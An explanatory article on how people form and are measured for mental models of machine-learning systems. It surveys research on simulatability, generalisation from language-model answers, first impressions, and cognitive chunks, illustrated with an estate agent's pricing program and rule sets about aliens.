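# How people form mental models of machine learning predictions, and why models of black boxes come out too simple

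## What is a mental model of a machine learning system, and how is it measured?

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to predict and explain what the system does. When the system is a machine learning model, a program that derives its own rule from examples, the mental model includes beliefs about what the program will predict, what would change the prediction, and which cases the program will get wrong. The idea comes from 1940s psychology. Researchers on human-computer interaction took it up in the 1980s, and researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine learning understandable to its users, now try to measure users' mental models.

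An estate agent uses a program that prices flats from their floor area, number of bathrooms, building age, distance to the nearest station and whether they have a roof terrace. To do more than repeat the program's price, she needs some beliefs about how the program behaves. She needs a rough idea of what it will return for a given flat, or she won't notice when she has typed 640 square metres instead of 64. If a seller asks whether a second bathroom would pay for itself, she needs a belief about how much it would change the program's price. She also needs some sense of which flats the program prices badly, so that she can use her own price for those. These beliefs make up her mental model of the program. Her whole model might be "about 5,000 euros a square metre", and that may work well for most of her week.

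### Predictions and black boxes

A machine learning prediction is the output that a model computes for an input, such as a price, a label for a photograph, or the probability that a borrower will default. It need not concern the future. A training algorithm, rather than a person, produces the rule that turns inputs into outputs. It adjusts numbers inside the model until the outputs are close to the known answers for a set of past cases, such as the sale prices of flats. The model then uses those numbers to predict the prices of new flats. The resulting rule may be short enough to write on a card (so much per square metre, minus so much for each year of age), or it may involve millions of numbers.

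A black box is a system whose workings a person cannot see or cannot follow. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), drawing on an earlier list by Ed Felten, treats these as separate obstacles. A company may keep an algorithm confidential as a trade secret, or an algorithm may be too complex for a layperson even though experts understand it well. Publishing the code would remove only the first obstacle.

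Whether a system is a black box also depends on who is looking at it. Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) recall in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* that customers found the recommender systems of around 2000 mysterious, while the people who built them saw ordinary data structures. After the neural network AlexNet did so well in an image-recognition contest in 2012, even the builders did not know why such networks worked, or which changes would make them better or worse.

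Simulatability is how well a person can work out the output a system will give for an input, which is what the estate agent needs to do. It differs from openness because an open system can score badly if the arithmetic is too long to do in the head, while the definition allows a black box to score well.

### Craik, Johnson-Laird and Norman

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that people think using a "small-scale model" of reality. In his account, a person translates an outside event into symbols, reasons with the symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. An engineer can find out this way that a bridge will hold a train before building it. One of Craik's examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea, but adds up oscillations of different frequencies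 into a sum that rises and falls as the water does. A model only has to share the "relation-structure" of the thing it imitates in the aspects that matter at the moment. The agent's 5,000 euros a square metre looks nothing like the inside of the pricing program either, but it can still serve as a model of the program as long as her figure and the program's go up and down together.

Philip Johnson-Laird, author of *Mental Models* (1983), built a theory of reasoning on a similar idea. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) summarises his view that people build a model of each possibility a description allows and draw the conclusions that hold in all of them. They are faster and more accurate when there is one possibility than when there are several. They also tend to represent what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false, which produces confident mistakes.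 For example, suppose people are told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or else Mark is standing at the window and looking into the garden. They are then told that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most conclude that she is watching television. This doesn't follow, because the part about Mark may be the true one, and Jane could then be kneeling by the fire without watching television. *What are mental models?*, an introduction on the theory's website, compares a mental model to a stick figure, which keeps the overall structure of a body but leaves out the fingers.

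Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) applied the idea to the machines people use. The target system is the device itself. The conceptual model is the account of the device that designers, teachers or engineers create, and it should be accurate, consistent and complete. The mental model is what the user has in mind, and it is usually none of those things. Norman adds a fourth item, the researcher's conception of the user's mental model, which is all that an experiment can produce.

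The designer cannot give users the conceptual model directly. It reaches them only through the system image, a term that IxDF's *Mental models*, an encyclopedia entry for designers, takes from Norman. For the estate agent, the system image is five boxes and a price. In machine learning, there may also be no finished conceptual model to compare with hers, because the people who built the pricing program know their data and training procedure but may not have a complete account of the rule it learned. Her model can then be compared only with the program's behaviour. This partly answers Schulz's complaint, in *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, that Norman's scheme makes the developer's view the final authority. The complaint is fair when a study marks a user's explanation against an expert's, but a comparison with the system's actual output doesn't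 depend on the developer's opinion.

Norman watched people use calculators, text editors, digital watches and cameras, and found that their mental models were incomplete and unstable. People forgot the details of devices they had not used for a while, and they attributed features of one calculator to another. They also had very limited ability to "run" their models, meaning to step through them mentally to predict what a device would do. Norman thought these flaws were tolerable because a mental model has to work but need not be technically accurate.

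### Function, structure and the cost of leaving things out

A mental model of a system can be functional or structural. A functional model consists of beliefs about which outputs follow from which inputs, for example that a roof terrace raises the price. A structural model consists of beliefs about the system's parts and how they produce the output, for example that the program learned from the past five years of sales. UC Irvine's lecture notes *Mental models* recommend functional models for everyday use and structural ones for breakdowns, and add that people find it hard to acquire a structural model from use alone. If the market dropped last month, an agent who knows about the five years of sales can work out that the program's prices are now too high, while an agent with only a functional model has to encounter bad prices first.

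Neither kind of model is ever complete, and neither needs to be. Norman's calculator users pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem. The four-function calculator needed two presses to clear everything, but the other types he tested needed none, and people pressed the button on those too. Their belief was wrong about most of the machines, but the extra presses took only a fraction of a second. Norman calls the habit a sensible simplification, since one rule covers every calculator and nobody has to keep count. But a vague idea of CLEAR was not enough for one person who had to clear the display halfway through a problem and balked, not knowing whether the stored numbers would be erased too.

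Every mental model is simplified, in that it leaves things out. Craik noted that any working model differs from the thing it imitates and so is "bound somewhere to break down". A mental model is oversimplified when it leaves out something the person's task depends on, and so predicts wrongly where it matters. This can't be judged from the mental model alone, because it depends on the task. For example, the rule "five thousand euros a square metre" is merely simplified for an agent who sells ordinary flats, but oversimplified for a colleague who sells penthouses.

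A wrong mental model can do much more harm than mispricing a flat. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a conference workshop, describe a programmer using a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files. The programmer believes that the agent cannot read the files named in .gitignore, a list of files that version-control software should skip. Someone who acts on this belief may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

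### Measuring by prediction

The most direct way to test a functional mental model is to show people an input and ask what the system will output. In the first experiment of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), laypeople saw an apartment's description and estimated the selling price a model would predict. The experimenters compared each estimate with the model's actual prediction. They varied the number of features and whether participants saw a clear model or a black box.

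The simulation error for one case is |*m* − *g*|, the absolute difference between the model's output, *m*, and the person's guess of that output, *g*. Here are three invented cases for the estate agent, who multiplies the floor area by 5,000.

| Flat | Program's output (€) | Her guess of it (€) | Simulation error (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 m² | 300,000 | 320,000 | 20,000 |
| 88 m² | 450,000 | 440,000 | 10,000 |
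| 100 m², roof terrace | 620,000 | 500,000 | 120,000 |

Her mean simulation error across the three flats is 50,000 euros, but on the ordinary ones it is 15,000, because almost all of the error comes from the flat with the terrace. A researcher who tested her only on ordinary flats would have recorded a good mental model. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, accordingly ask for a clear rationale for the choice of test cases.

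Simulation error does not depend on a flat's true value, which the table leaves out. If the third flat later sold for 510,000 euros, the agent's guess would have been closer to the sale price than the program's estimate, but her simulation error would still be 120,000. It is harder to spot when someone scores well without any beliefs about the program. If the program is accurate, a person who knows flats can do this by guessing what each flat is worth. Cases where the program is wrong or behaves oddly separate knowledge of the program from knowledge of the world.

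Counterfactual questions ask how the output would change if an input changed, such as what the program would return for the third flat without its terrace. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested users on both simulation and "what if" tasks with three kinds of model: decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions; logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get a probability; and neural networks. The neural networks were the hardest to follow, though according to the paper a small network may be easier than a very large tree. These questions test beliefs around one case, which may not apply to others. The agent could know what a terrace adds to a flat of 100 square metres but not what it adds to a studio.

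Other tests ask people to predict the system's errors, in effect drawing its error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants expected the system to be correct in 67.3% of cases, when it was correct in 42.9%, so in at least 24.4% of cases they expected a right answer and got a wrong one. Matching totals would not have proved much, because a person can predict the right number of errors but assign all of them to the wrong cases.

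### Measuring by asking

None of these tests shows why a person guessed as they did, so researchers also ask people about their thinking. Hoffman and colleagues list nearly a dozen methods for doing this, with their weaknesses. Thinking aloud while working produces rich material but leaves a lot of transcript to analyse. Interviews can probe particular beliefs, but the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill. Drawings and concept maps show how a person thinks the system's parts connect, but they take time to make.

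In a teach-back task, the user explains the system in their own words. The researcher can score this explanation by breaking an expert's explanation into pieces and counting how many appear in the user's. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, break one expert explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The count suggests how complete the user's explanation is, but it doesn't measure how well the user can predict the system's behavior. A driver could score poorly and still know exactly what the car will do on a hill.

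Researchers can also infer beliefs from what people do. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues that researchers can study players' mental models through records of their play in a game with an AI, in addition to what players consciously report. This method doesn't depend on what people can put into words, but more than one belief will usually fit each move.

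The easiest method is to ask people how well they understand the system, but it is also the least trustworthy. People overestimate how well they understand complex systems, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Hoffman and colleagues note that having to spell out an explanation can correct this bias. Their questionnaire on satisfaction with explanations measures how well users feel they understand the system. When they tested it, eight volunteers rated good explanations higher than sparse and partly false ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. Even with a larger sample, such ratings would not measure whether users could predict the system's behavior.

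### Why the measures disagree

These methods don't all rank people in the same order. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people with adequate diagrams of a system did no better at predicting it, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it. In the 2021 version of the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues found that participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at simulating its predictions. But participants who saw a clear model were worse at detecting and correcting its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

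A person can predict a system's outputs well while being wrong about how it works. Suppose the agent believes that the program looks at the photographs and favours bright rooms, when it actually responds to the age of the building and never receives the photographs. New buildings in her district have large windows, so brightness and age go together and her guesses come out close. Her functional model is good across the flats she has seen, but her structural model is false, so she will guess wrong when she comes to a bright loft in an old warehouse. A person can also know the formula exactly and be unable to work it out in their head, which was Norman's point about calculators.

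For this reason, Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method per study and asking participants to give a confidence rating and a reason, in their own words, for each prediction. They also suggest that if the mental models of 10 to 12 representative participants correspond to their performance, later studies can measure performance instead of mental models. That seems reasonable for cases of the same kind, but the warehouse loft example is a reason not to extend it to new kinds.

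In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that researchers chose their methods based more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory, particularly for predictive and explainable AI. Some studies evaluated people's understanding of one system, while others investigated lay theories of a whole class of systems. Many of the beliefs they collected fitted neither the functional nor the structural type of mental model, because people reasoned by analogy or treated the system as if it were a person.

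Sanchez, Yun and colleagues add that researchers often use "mental model" interchangeably with related terms such as folk theories, which are people's informal beliefs about how an algorithm works. They sort the methods into researcher-led questions, participant-led accounts such as thinking aloud, structured judgments such as prediction tests, and artifacts such as drawings. Each type of method makes its own assumptions about what a mental model is, and they list as an open question whether results can be compared across studies. An "accurate" mental model may mean a low simulation error in one study and an explanation that matched an expert's in another.

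## How do people work out what a system will predict?

People work out what a system will predict mostly by watching what it does. They notice which inputs and outputs seem to go together, form a rule, apply it to the next case, and revise it when the output isn't what they expected.

The estate agent could have reached her figure of 5,000 euros a square metre by entering a few flats, seeing that the larger ones got higher prices, and dividing price by floor area. The rule works until she enters the flat with the roof terrace, which the system prices 120,000 euros higher than she expected. The terrace is the obvious explanation, but if the building is also new and close to a station, she can't tell from one flat which of these made the difference. She could check by entering the same flat again without the terrace. If she doesn't, she will carry on with a revised rule that fits everything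 she has seen so far but may still be wrong.

She also started with an idea of what to look at, because she knows what makes a flat expensive. A person who has seen little or nothing of a system can most easily get such ideas from how they would do the task themselves.

### Starting from oneself

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested how well people could predict the answers of an image classifier that sorted pictures into baseball and not baseball. The 149 participants, all from Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, saw 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they said whether it showed baseball and whether the classifier would label it as baseball, and then they learned the classifier's actual answer.

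The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block, so anyone who assumed it was always right would have scored 14. Participants who saw only the pictures averaged 12.0 in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. To score below 14, they must have predicted more mistakes on pictures it got right than on pictures it got wrong. In their written reasons, they cited bats, gloves, players, fields and whether a picture was clearly baseball, which are the things a person would look for. Some of the better performers moved away from this, including one who decided that the field and the uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves. A weaker performer wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion." In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants didn't learn to predict a classifier and tended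 to credit it with aspects of their own vision.

From the second block on, half of the participants also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, which were other pictures for which the classifier's neural network had computed similar features. This group averaged 13.9 and then 14.3, significantly better than the others but barely above what they could have scored by always trusting the classifier. Seeing the neighbours also made participants' own answers about whether a picture showed baseball less accurate, dropping from 98.9% correct in the first block to 92.4% in the second. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to classify the pictures a little like the machine did.

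Baseball pictures have a correct label, which gives people and the classifier something in common. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) studied economic choices, where the right answer depends on what a person wants. In January 2025, the researchers paid 300 Americans to make nine choices about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted the average choice of GPT-4o, a language model (a program that generates text) from OpenAI that was told to choose for a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true average. The averages for three of the problems were as follows.

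| Problem | People chose | People predicted for GPT-4o | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a stranger some of 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Bet some of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Guess two-thirds of the group's average guess (0 to 100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 |

He and colleagues turn these distances into a score:

*r* = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

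Here *P* is the average prediction, *Y* is GPT-4o's average choice and *X* is the average choice people made for themselves. A score of 1 means that people predicted GPT-4o's choice exactly, and 0 means that they predicted the average human choice instead. Of the nine problems, giving to a stranger had the highest score, 0.20, and the guessing game had the lowest, 0.08. The score measures distance but not direction, so it overstates how well participants did in the betting problem. They scored 0.15 even though they predicted that GPT-4o would bet more than people did, when it bet far less.

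Participants relied on their own choices as well as on the human average. A participant who gave the stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a giving problem they had never answered themselves, so they weren't just repeating a number they had typed a few minutes earlier. A second group of 300 people predicted other participants' choices. They projected their own choices to a similar degree but came much closer to the truth on average. Participants with more experience of AI tools showed no sign of predicting GPT-4o better.

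People also assume that what is hard for them is hard for a system. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard than the others. The 911 participants who estimated its chances still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Their estimates fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of 222 participants who estimated the chances of a randomly chosen person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65), so they made some allowance for the difference between ChatGPT and people.

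This allowance can be large. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points on average and another person to beat them by only 0.8, although the researchers had matched the AI's accuracy to that of the other people. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for another person but barely changed it for the AI. Perhaps people start from themselves when they have no other idea of how a machine behaves, as with giving away tokens, but stop doing so when they already believe that machines are good at the task, such as retrieving facts.

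### Generalising from one answer

After people see a system answer one question, they have to decide what that answer tells them about how it will answer others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to a different question, and let them change their estimate. The change is *b*(*x* | *x′*) − *b*(*x*), where *b*(*x*) is the first estimate for question *x* and *b*(*x* | *x′*) is the estimate after seeing the answer to *x′*.

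The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of tests for language models, one covering school and professional subjects and the other containing tasks meant to be hard for such models. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. That was reasonable, since a correct answer about a sitcom is weak evidence about arithmetic, but random pairs would have wasted most of the survey. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to pick out pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and retrained it after each stage. They collected 18,972 judgements.

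People changed their minds in patterns that BERT could learn. For 10,000 random pairs, it predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a right answer. The effect also depends on difficulty. In one example, a right answer to an easy question about colour barely raises people's confidence that the system will answer a hard chemistry question correctly, while a wrong answer lowers it.

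Dreyfuss and Raux found the same pattern in their mathematics experiment. Participants lowered their estimates more when ChatGPT failed a problem that people find easy, and raised them more when it solved one that people find hard. This would be a good way to judge a student, but it misled them about ChatGPT, whose success on these problems was unrelated to how hard people find them.

When people judge a system, how human its mistakes look can matter as much as how bad they are. In a field experiment with about 900 current or expecting parents, Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants real errors by a parenting-advice chatbot. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, one wrong answer might explain where in the car to install the seat, while a stranger one might recommend a baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of error in the experiment as equally useless, but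 participants who saw the stranger kind lowered their estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more. They were also less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%), although most of its answers were very useful.

Vafa and his co-authors use their data to argue that a more capable model can serve people worse. Suppose one model answers all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. A second model also answers all multivariable calculus questions correctly, but fails on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user who tries both might conclude, correctly, that the first is only good for arithmetic and, wrongly, that the second is good for all mathematics. If the user then gives the first model only arithmetic and the second equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first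 will get every question right and the second will get two-thirds right.

To see whether anything like this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. The score for one case is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's belief that it will, and *α* is the extra weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the average so that the highest possible score is 1. Each *α* corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). With *α* = 1 the user needs to be 50% sure, and with *α* = 99 the user needs to be 99% sure, as someone seeking medical advice might want to be. These are the scores for the smallest and largest gaps between belief and performance at issue, those of Alpaca, a small model, and GPT-4, the most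 capable of the eight.

| Confidence the user requires | Alpaca (7B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. The paper's explanation is that people see a large model get something right and then overestimate how well it will do on other questions. For example, Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered which position Claire would play in a football match after a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical question about Alice. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

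The reversal in the table is small. GPT-4 still leads at 90%, and at 99% it trails Alpaca by 0.013, an estimate based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. With so much weight on wrong answers, the 99% column measures almost nothing except how much people doubted each model on questions it got wrong. Their average confidence on those questions works out at roughly 60% for both models, which is far too high, and is only slightly higher for GPT-4. The scores also rely on BERT's estimates of what people would think, and the survey questions didn't name a model. Someone who knows they are using GPT-4 may generalise differently from someone judging an anonymous system.

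All eight models date from 2024 or earlier. Whether the same thing happens with the models of 2026 depends on which questions they still get wrong. If a model fails only on questions that look hard to people, its users will generalise well, however capable it is. Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they get to know language models, and recommend collecting new judgements over time.

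Later work, though it used older models, suggests that people still find it difficult to generalise from an answer. In the user study in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Without explanations, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were right 82% of the time on follow-ups that adjusted a quantity or degree, but only 36% of the time on those that reversed an assumption. With so few participants the exact figures don't mean much, but the study tested prediction directly, and accuracy varied widely between types of question.

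People may also generalise more freely about machines than about each other. Kelly and colleagues' trivia questions covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Even after feedback, participants expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person. The actual scores were correlated across topics to a similar degree for the AI systems and the people.

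### First impressions and practice

The order in which people see a system's successes and failures affects what they believe about it. Nourani and colleagues varied whether users saw a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that users who saw the strengths first made significantly more errors because they went along with the system too readily. Users who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do.

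Kelly and colleagues, who discuss the same research, note that people with a positive first impression estimated the system's performance more accurately, so a bad first impression does not necessarily produce a better mental model. The two results are compatible. A user can know roughly how often a system is right and still miss its errors, while one who distrusts it from the start will check more and catch more errors but have a worse idea of its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues therefore measured how well people predicted the system's overall performance, which is less demanding than predicting its output case by case. Their related paper, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), examines how users' existing knowledge of the subject changes the effect of early experience on trust.

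In the trivia experiment, practice only partly corrected people's first impressions. Two-thirds of the participants learned the other player's real score after each set. They adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. In the sixteenth set, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. They also noticed that the AI was better at some topics than at others but underestimated the differences, so their estimates for each topic stayed too close to its overall average.

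A game gives people more information about a system than a score does, because they see each move and can respond to it. Kelly and colleagues describe experiments in which Gero and colleagues used a cooperative word game to derive three components of a player's mental model of an AI partner: what the partner knows, how it behaves locally, and how it behaves globally. A player might learn that the AI knows a lot of geography without being able to guess its next clue. Players with a more accurate picture of their partner tended to do better in the game. This doesn't show that playing makes mental models accurate, since better players may simply be quicker to understand their partner.

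### What people hear about a system

Practice can help only people who find out what the system did. The estate agent gets a price for every flat she enters, but a user of a social media feed sees only the posts that the algorithm selected. If a friend's posts stop appearing, the user can't easily tell whether the algorithm ranked them lower or the friend stopped posting. Users fill in what they can't see with folk theories. A user may believe that commenting on a friend's posts brings them back, because it seemed to work once or other users insist that it does. The belief may be true, but ordinary use of the feed gives the user few chances to find out if it isn't.

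People also hear about systems from companies and the press before they use them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without AI expertise to watch no video or one of three short videos. The videos presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos changed how people felt about language models, but not which capacities they thought the models had.

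The researchers repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and got the same result. This time they also asked participants to look up facts with a language model's help. The machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. The researchers didn't ask anyone to predict a model's output in either experiment.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) used written descriptions instead of videos. Its four experiments, with 2,702 participants, described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Sentience did more to make people attribute a mind to the AI and give it moral consideration, while autonomy did more to make it seem threatening. Participants also inferred each capacity from the other, but sentience made the AI seem autonomous more than autonomy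 made it seem sentient. The experiments recorded only opinions. These could affect what people predict, such as whether a companion will remember yesterday's conversation, but that would need a separate test.

Dreyfuss and Raux came closer to such a test. They gave 117 participants two sets of mathematics problems, labelled blue and green. People were right on 78% of the blue problems, which people find easy, and 23% of the green ones. The AI was right on 66% of each set, so the best decision was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the AI. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to a person or to the AI, saw whether each choice had succeeded, and finally decided who should handle each colour. For about half of the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers, and the instructions described it as if it were taking actions. For the rest, it was a "black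 box" without any human touches.

Even after 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of those with the humanlike AI gave it both colours, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The share who made the best decision was 55% with the humanlike AI and 73% with the black box, a difference that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The experiment measured choices rather than predictions, but participants had to learn where the AI did better than people in order to choose well. Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation is that people have less reason to assume that a system without human features will do badly on the same problems they find hard.

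## What are cognitive chunks, and which kinds of complexity are hardest?

A cognitive chunk is a group of items that a person thinks of as one unit. Familiar chunks let people keep more of a system in mind at once, but new ones take effort to use. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to work out predictions from written rules. Each new concept in the rules added about 6 seconds to the time people needed, while each extra line added only about 1 second.

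The estate agent uses chunks without noticing. She thinks of a "new-build by the station" as one kind of flat. The pricing program receives the same flat as a building age and a distance, and a trainee in her office would have to keep both in mind. The agent holds only one chunk, so she has more room to think about the bathrooms and the roof terrace when she guesses what price the program will give.

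### How many chunks fit in memory

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller examined what limits immediate memory, which is how much a person can repeat back after hearing it once. People can repeat about seven digits. A word picked from a list of a thousand carries about three times as much information as a digit, so if the limit were on information, people would manage only two or three such words. In an experiment by Hayes, they managed about five. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a limited number of chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one contains.

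People can therefore remember more by forming larger chunks. Someone new to Morse code hears each dot and dash separately, but with practice hears letters, then words, then whole phrases. Miller also describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith, who found that 20 people could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones). Smith then taught them to give groups of digits new names. For example, renaming each group of three as a single digit from 0 to 7 turns 101000100111001110 into 504716.

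After five or ten minutes of study, people could repeat more binary digits than before, but not as many as Miller and Smith had expected. Miller thought people lost part of one group because they were still translating the previous one. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

Miller didn't insist on the number seven, and later estimates are lower. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* contrasts his seven unrelated digits with the four chunks that Nelson Cowan proposed, such as 911 007 101 123. This example has twelve digits, but someone who recognizes 911 as the American emergency number and 007 as James Bond has much less to remember. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, Cowan's limit of three to five items applies when grouping and long-term memory help as little as possible. *Colors,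 characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who couldn't silently rehearse a list recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or well-learned pairs.

The limit also depends on the material. People can recall around eight digits but only one or two shaded cubes, and psychologists still debate how to define and measure capacity, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains. The estate agent's program has five inputs, which would fit within a limit of seven chunks, but with a limit of three she would have to combine some of them or leave some out.

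### Chunks depend on what a person knows

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who then rebuilt them from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had roughly 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

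The master's memory was therefore not better in general. Chase and Simon proposed that he recognised familiar groups of pieces and stored a label for each one, which took about two seconds. He could then use each label to retrieve its pieces from long-term memory. If a master remembers more than 20 pieces but has space for only about five chunks, each chunk must contain four or five pieces.

The experiment had only one player at each level, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but it repeated what Adriaan de Groot had already found with stronger players. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* discusses later evidence that corrects one detail. Experts also remember random material from their own field better than other people do, perhaps because some familiar patterns turn up by chance.

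Whether something is a chunk therefore depends on the person looking at it. Chunks help people with experience, but can also mislead them. The agent's chunks come from years of selling flats, and the program may not divide flats up in the same way. Suppose it adds a lot to the price within 200 metres of a station and almost nothing beyond that. If she counts anything within a ten-minute walk as "by the station", her chunk combines flats that the program prices very differently. Miller noticed something similar in eyewitnesses, whose mistakes follow from the words they used to store what they saw.

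### Rules about aliens

Chess masters and telegraph operators spend years forming their chunks, but Lage and colleagues tested how people handle unfamiliar chunks in the description of a machine learning model. They used decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. An algorithm can learn a decision set from data or produce one that imitates a more complicated model, but the researchers wrote theirs by hand to control the complexity of each.

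Participants read rules that a system had supposedly learned about aliens. In the recipe version, the rules matched foods to circumstances, such as the weekend, and in the clinical version they matched medicines to symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so they couldn't do well just by knowing about food, whereas someone who knows about flats can guess many of the pricing program's predictions.

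Each participant answered simulation questions, which asked what the system would recommend, and verification questions, which asked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules. They also answered counterfactual questions, which asked whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right.

The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments, and told them to be accurate first and fast second. They analysed only 367 of them, mainly because the others didn't get a full set of three practice questions right in two attempts. The six experiments tested three types of complexity in each of the two versions:

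- **Size:** the set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each rule's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- **Chunks:** the set had 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, each built from several inputs, and these either had names or did not.
- **Repetition:** the facts about the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

A named chunk is defined on its own line, and the rules then use only its name. If a chunk is unnamed, the rules spell out the whole combination every time. Here are two invented rule sets with named chunks. The alien is sleepy, the weather is windy and it is the weekend.

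| | One chunk | Three chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | restless = windy or humming | restless = windy or humming |
| Definition | | festive = weekend or laughing |
| Definition | | weary = sleepy or sneezing |
| Rule 1 | restless and weekend and sleepy → grains | restless and festive and weary → grains |
| Rule 2 | restless and weekend and snowing → fruit | restless and festive and snowing → fruit |
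| Rule 3 | restless and sleepy and hungry → dairy | restless and weary and hungry → dairy |
| Rule 4 | weekend and sleepy and hungry → vegetables | festive and weary and hungry → vegetables |

With one chunk, the reader looks up "restless", sees "windy" in the definition, and concludes that the alien is restless. The facts about the alien already include the weekend and its sleepiness, so rule 1 applies and the answer is grains. With three chunks, the answer is the same, but the reader has to look up "restless", "festive" and "weary" and remember all three results to apply rule 1.

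The same rules can illustrate a counterfactual question. If it were snowing and the alien were no longer sleepy, would it still be happy with rice? It would not, because rule 2 would apply instead of rule 1, and rice is not a fruit. To answer, the reader has to go through the rules twice, first for the original alien and then for the changed one.

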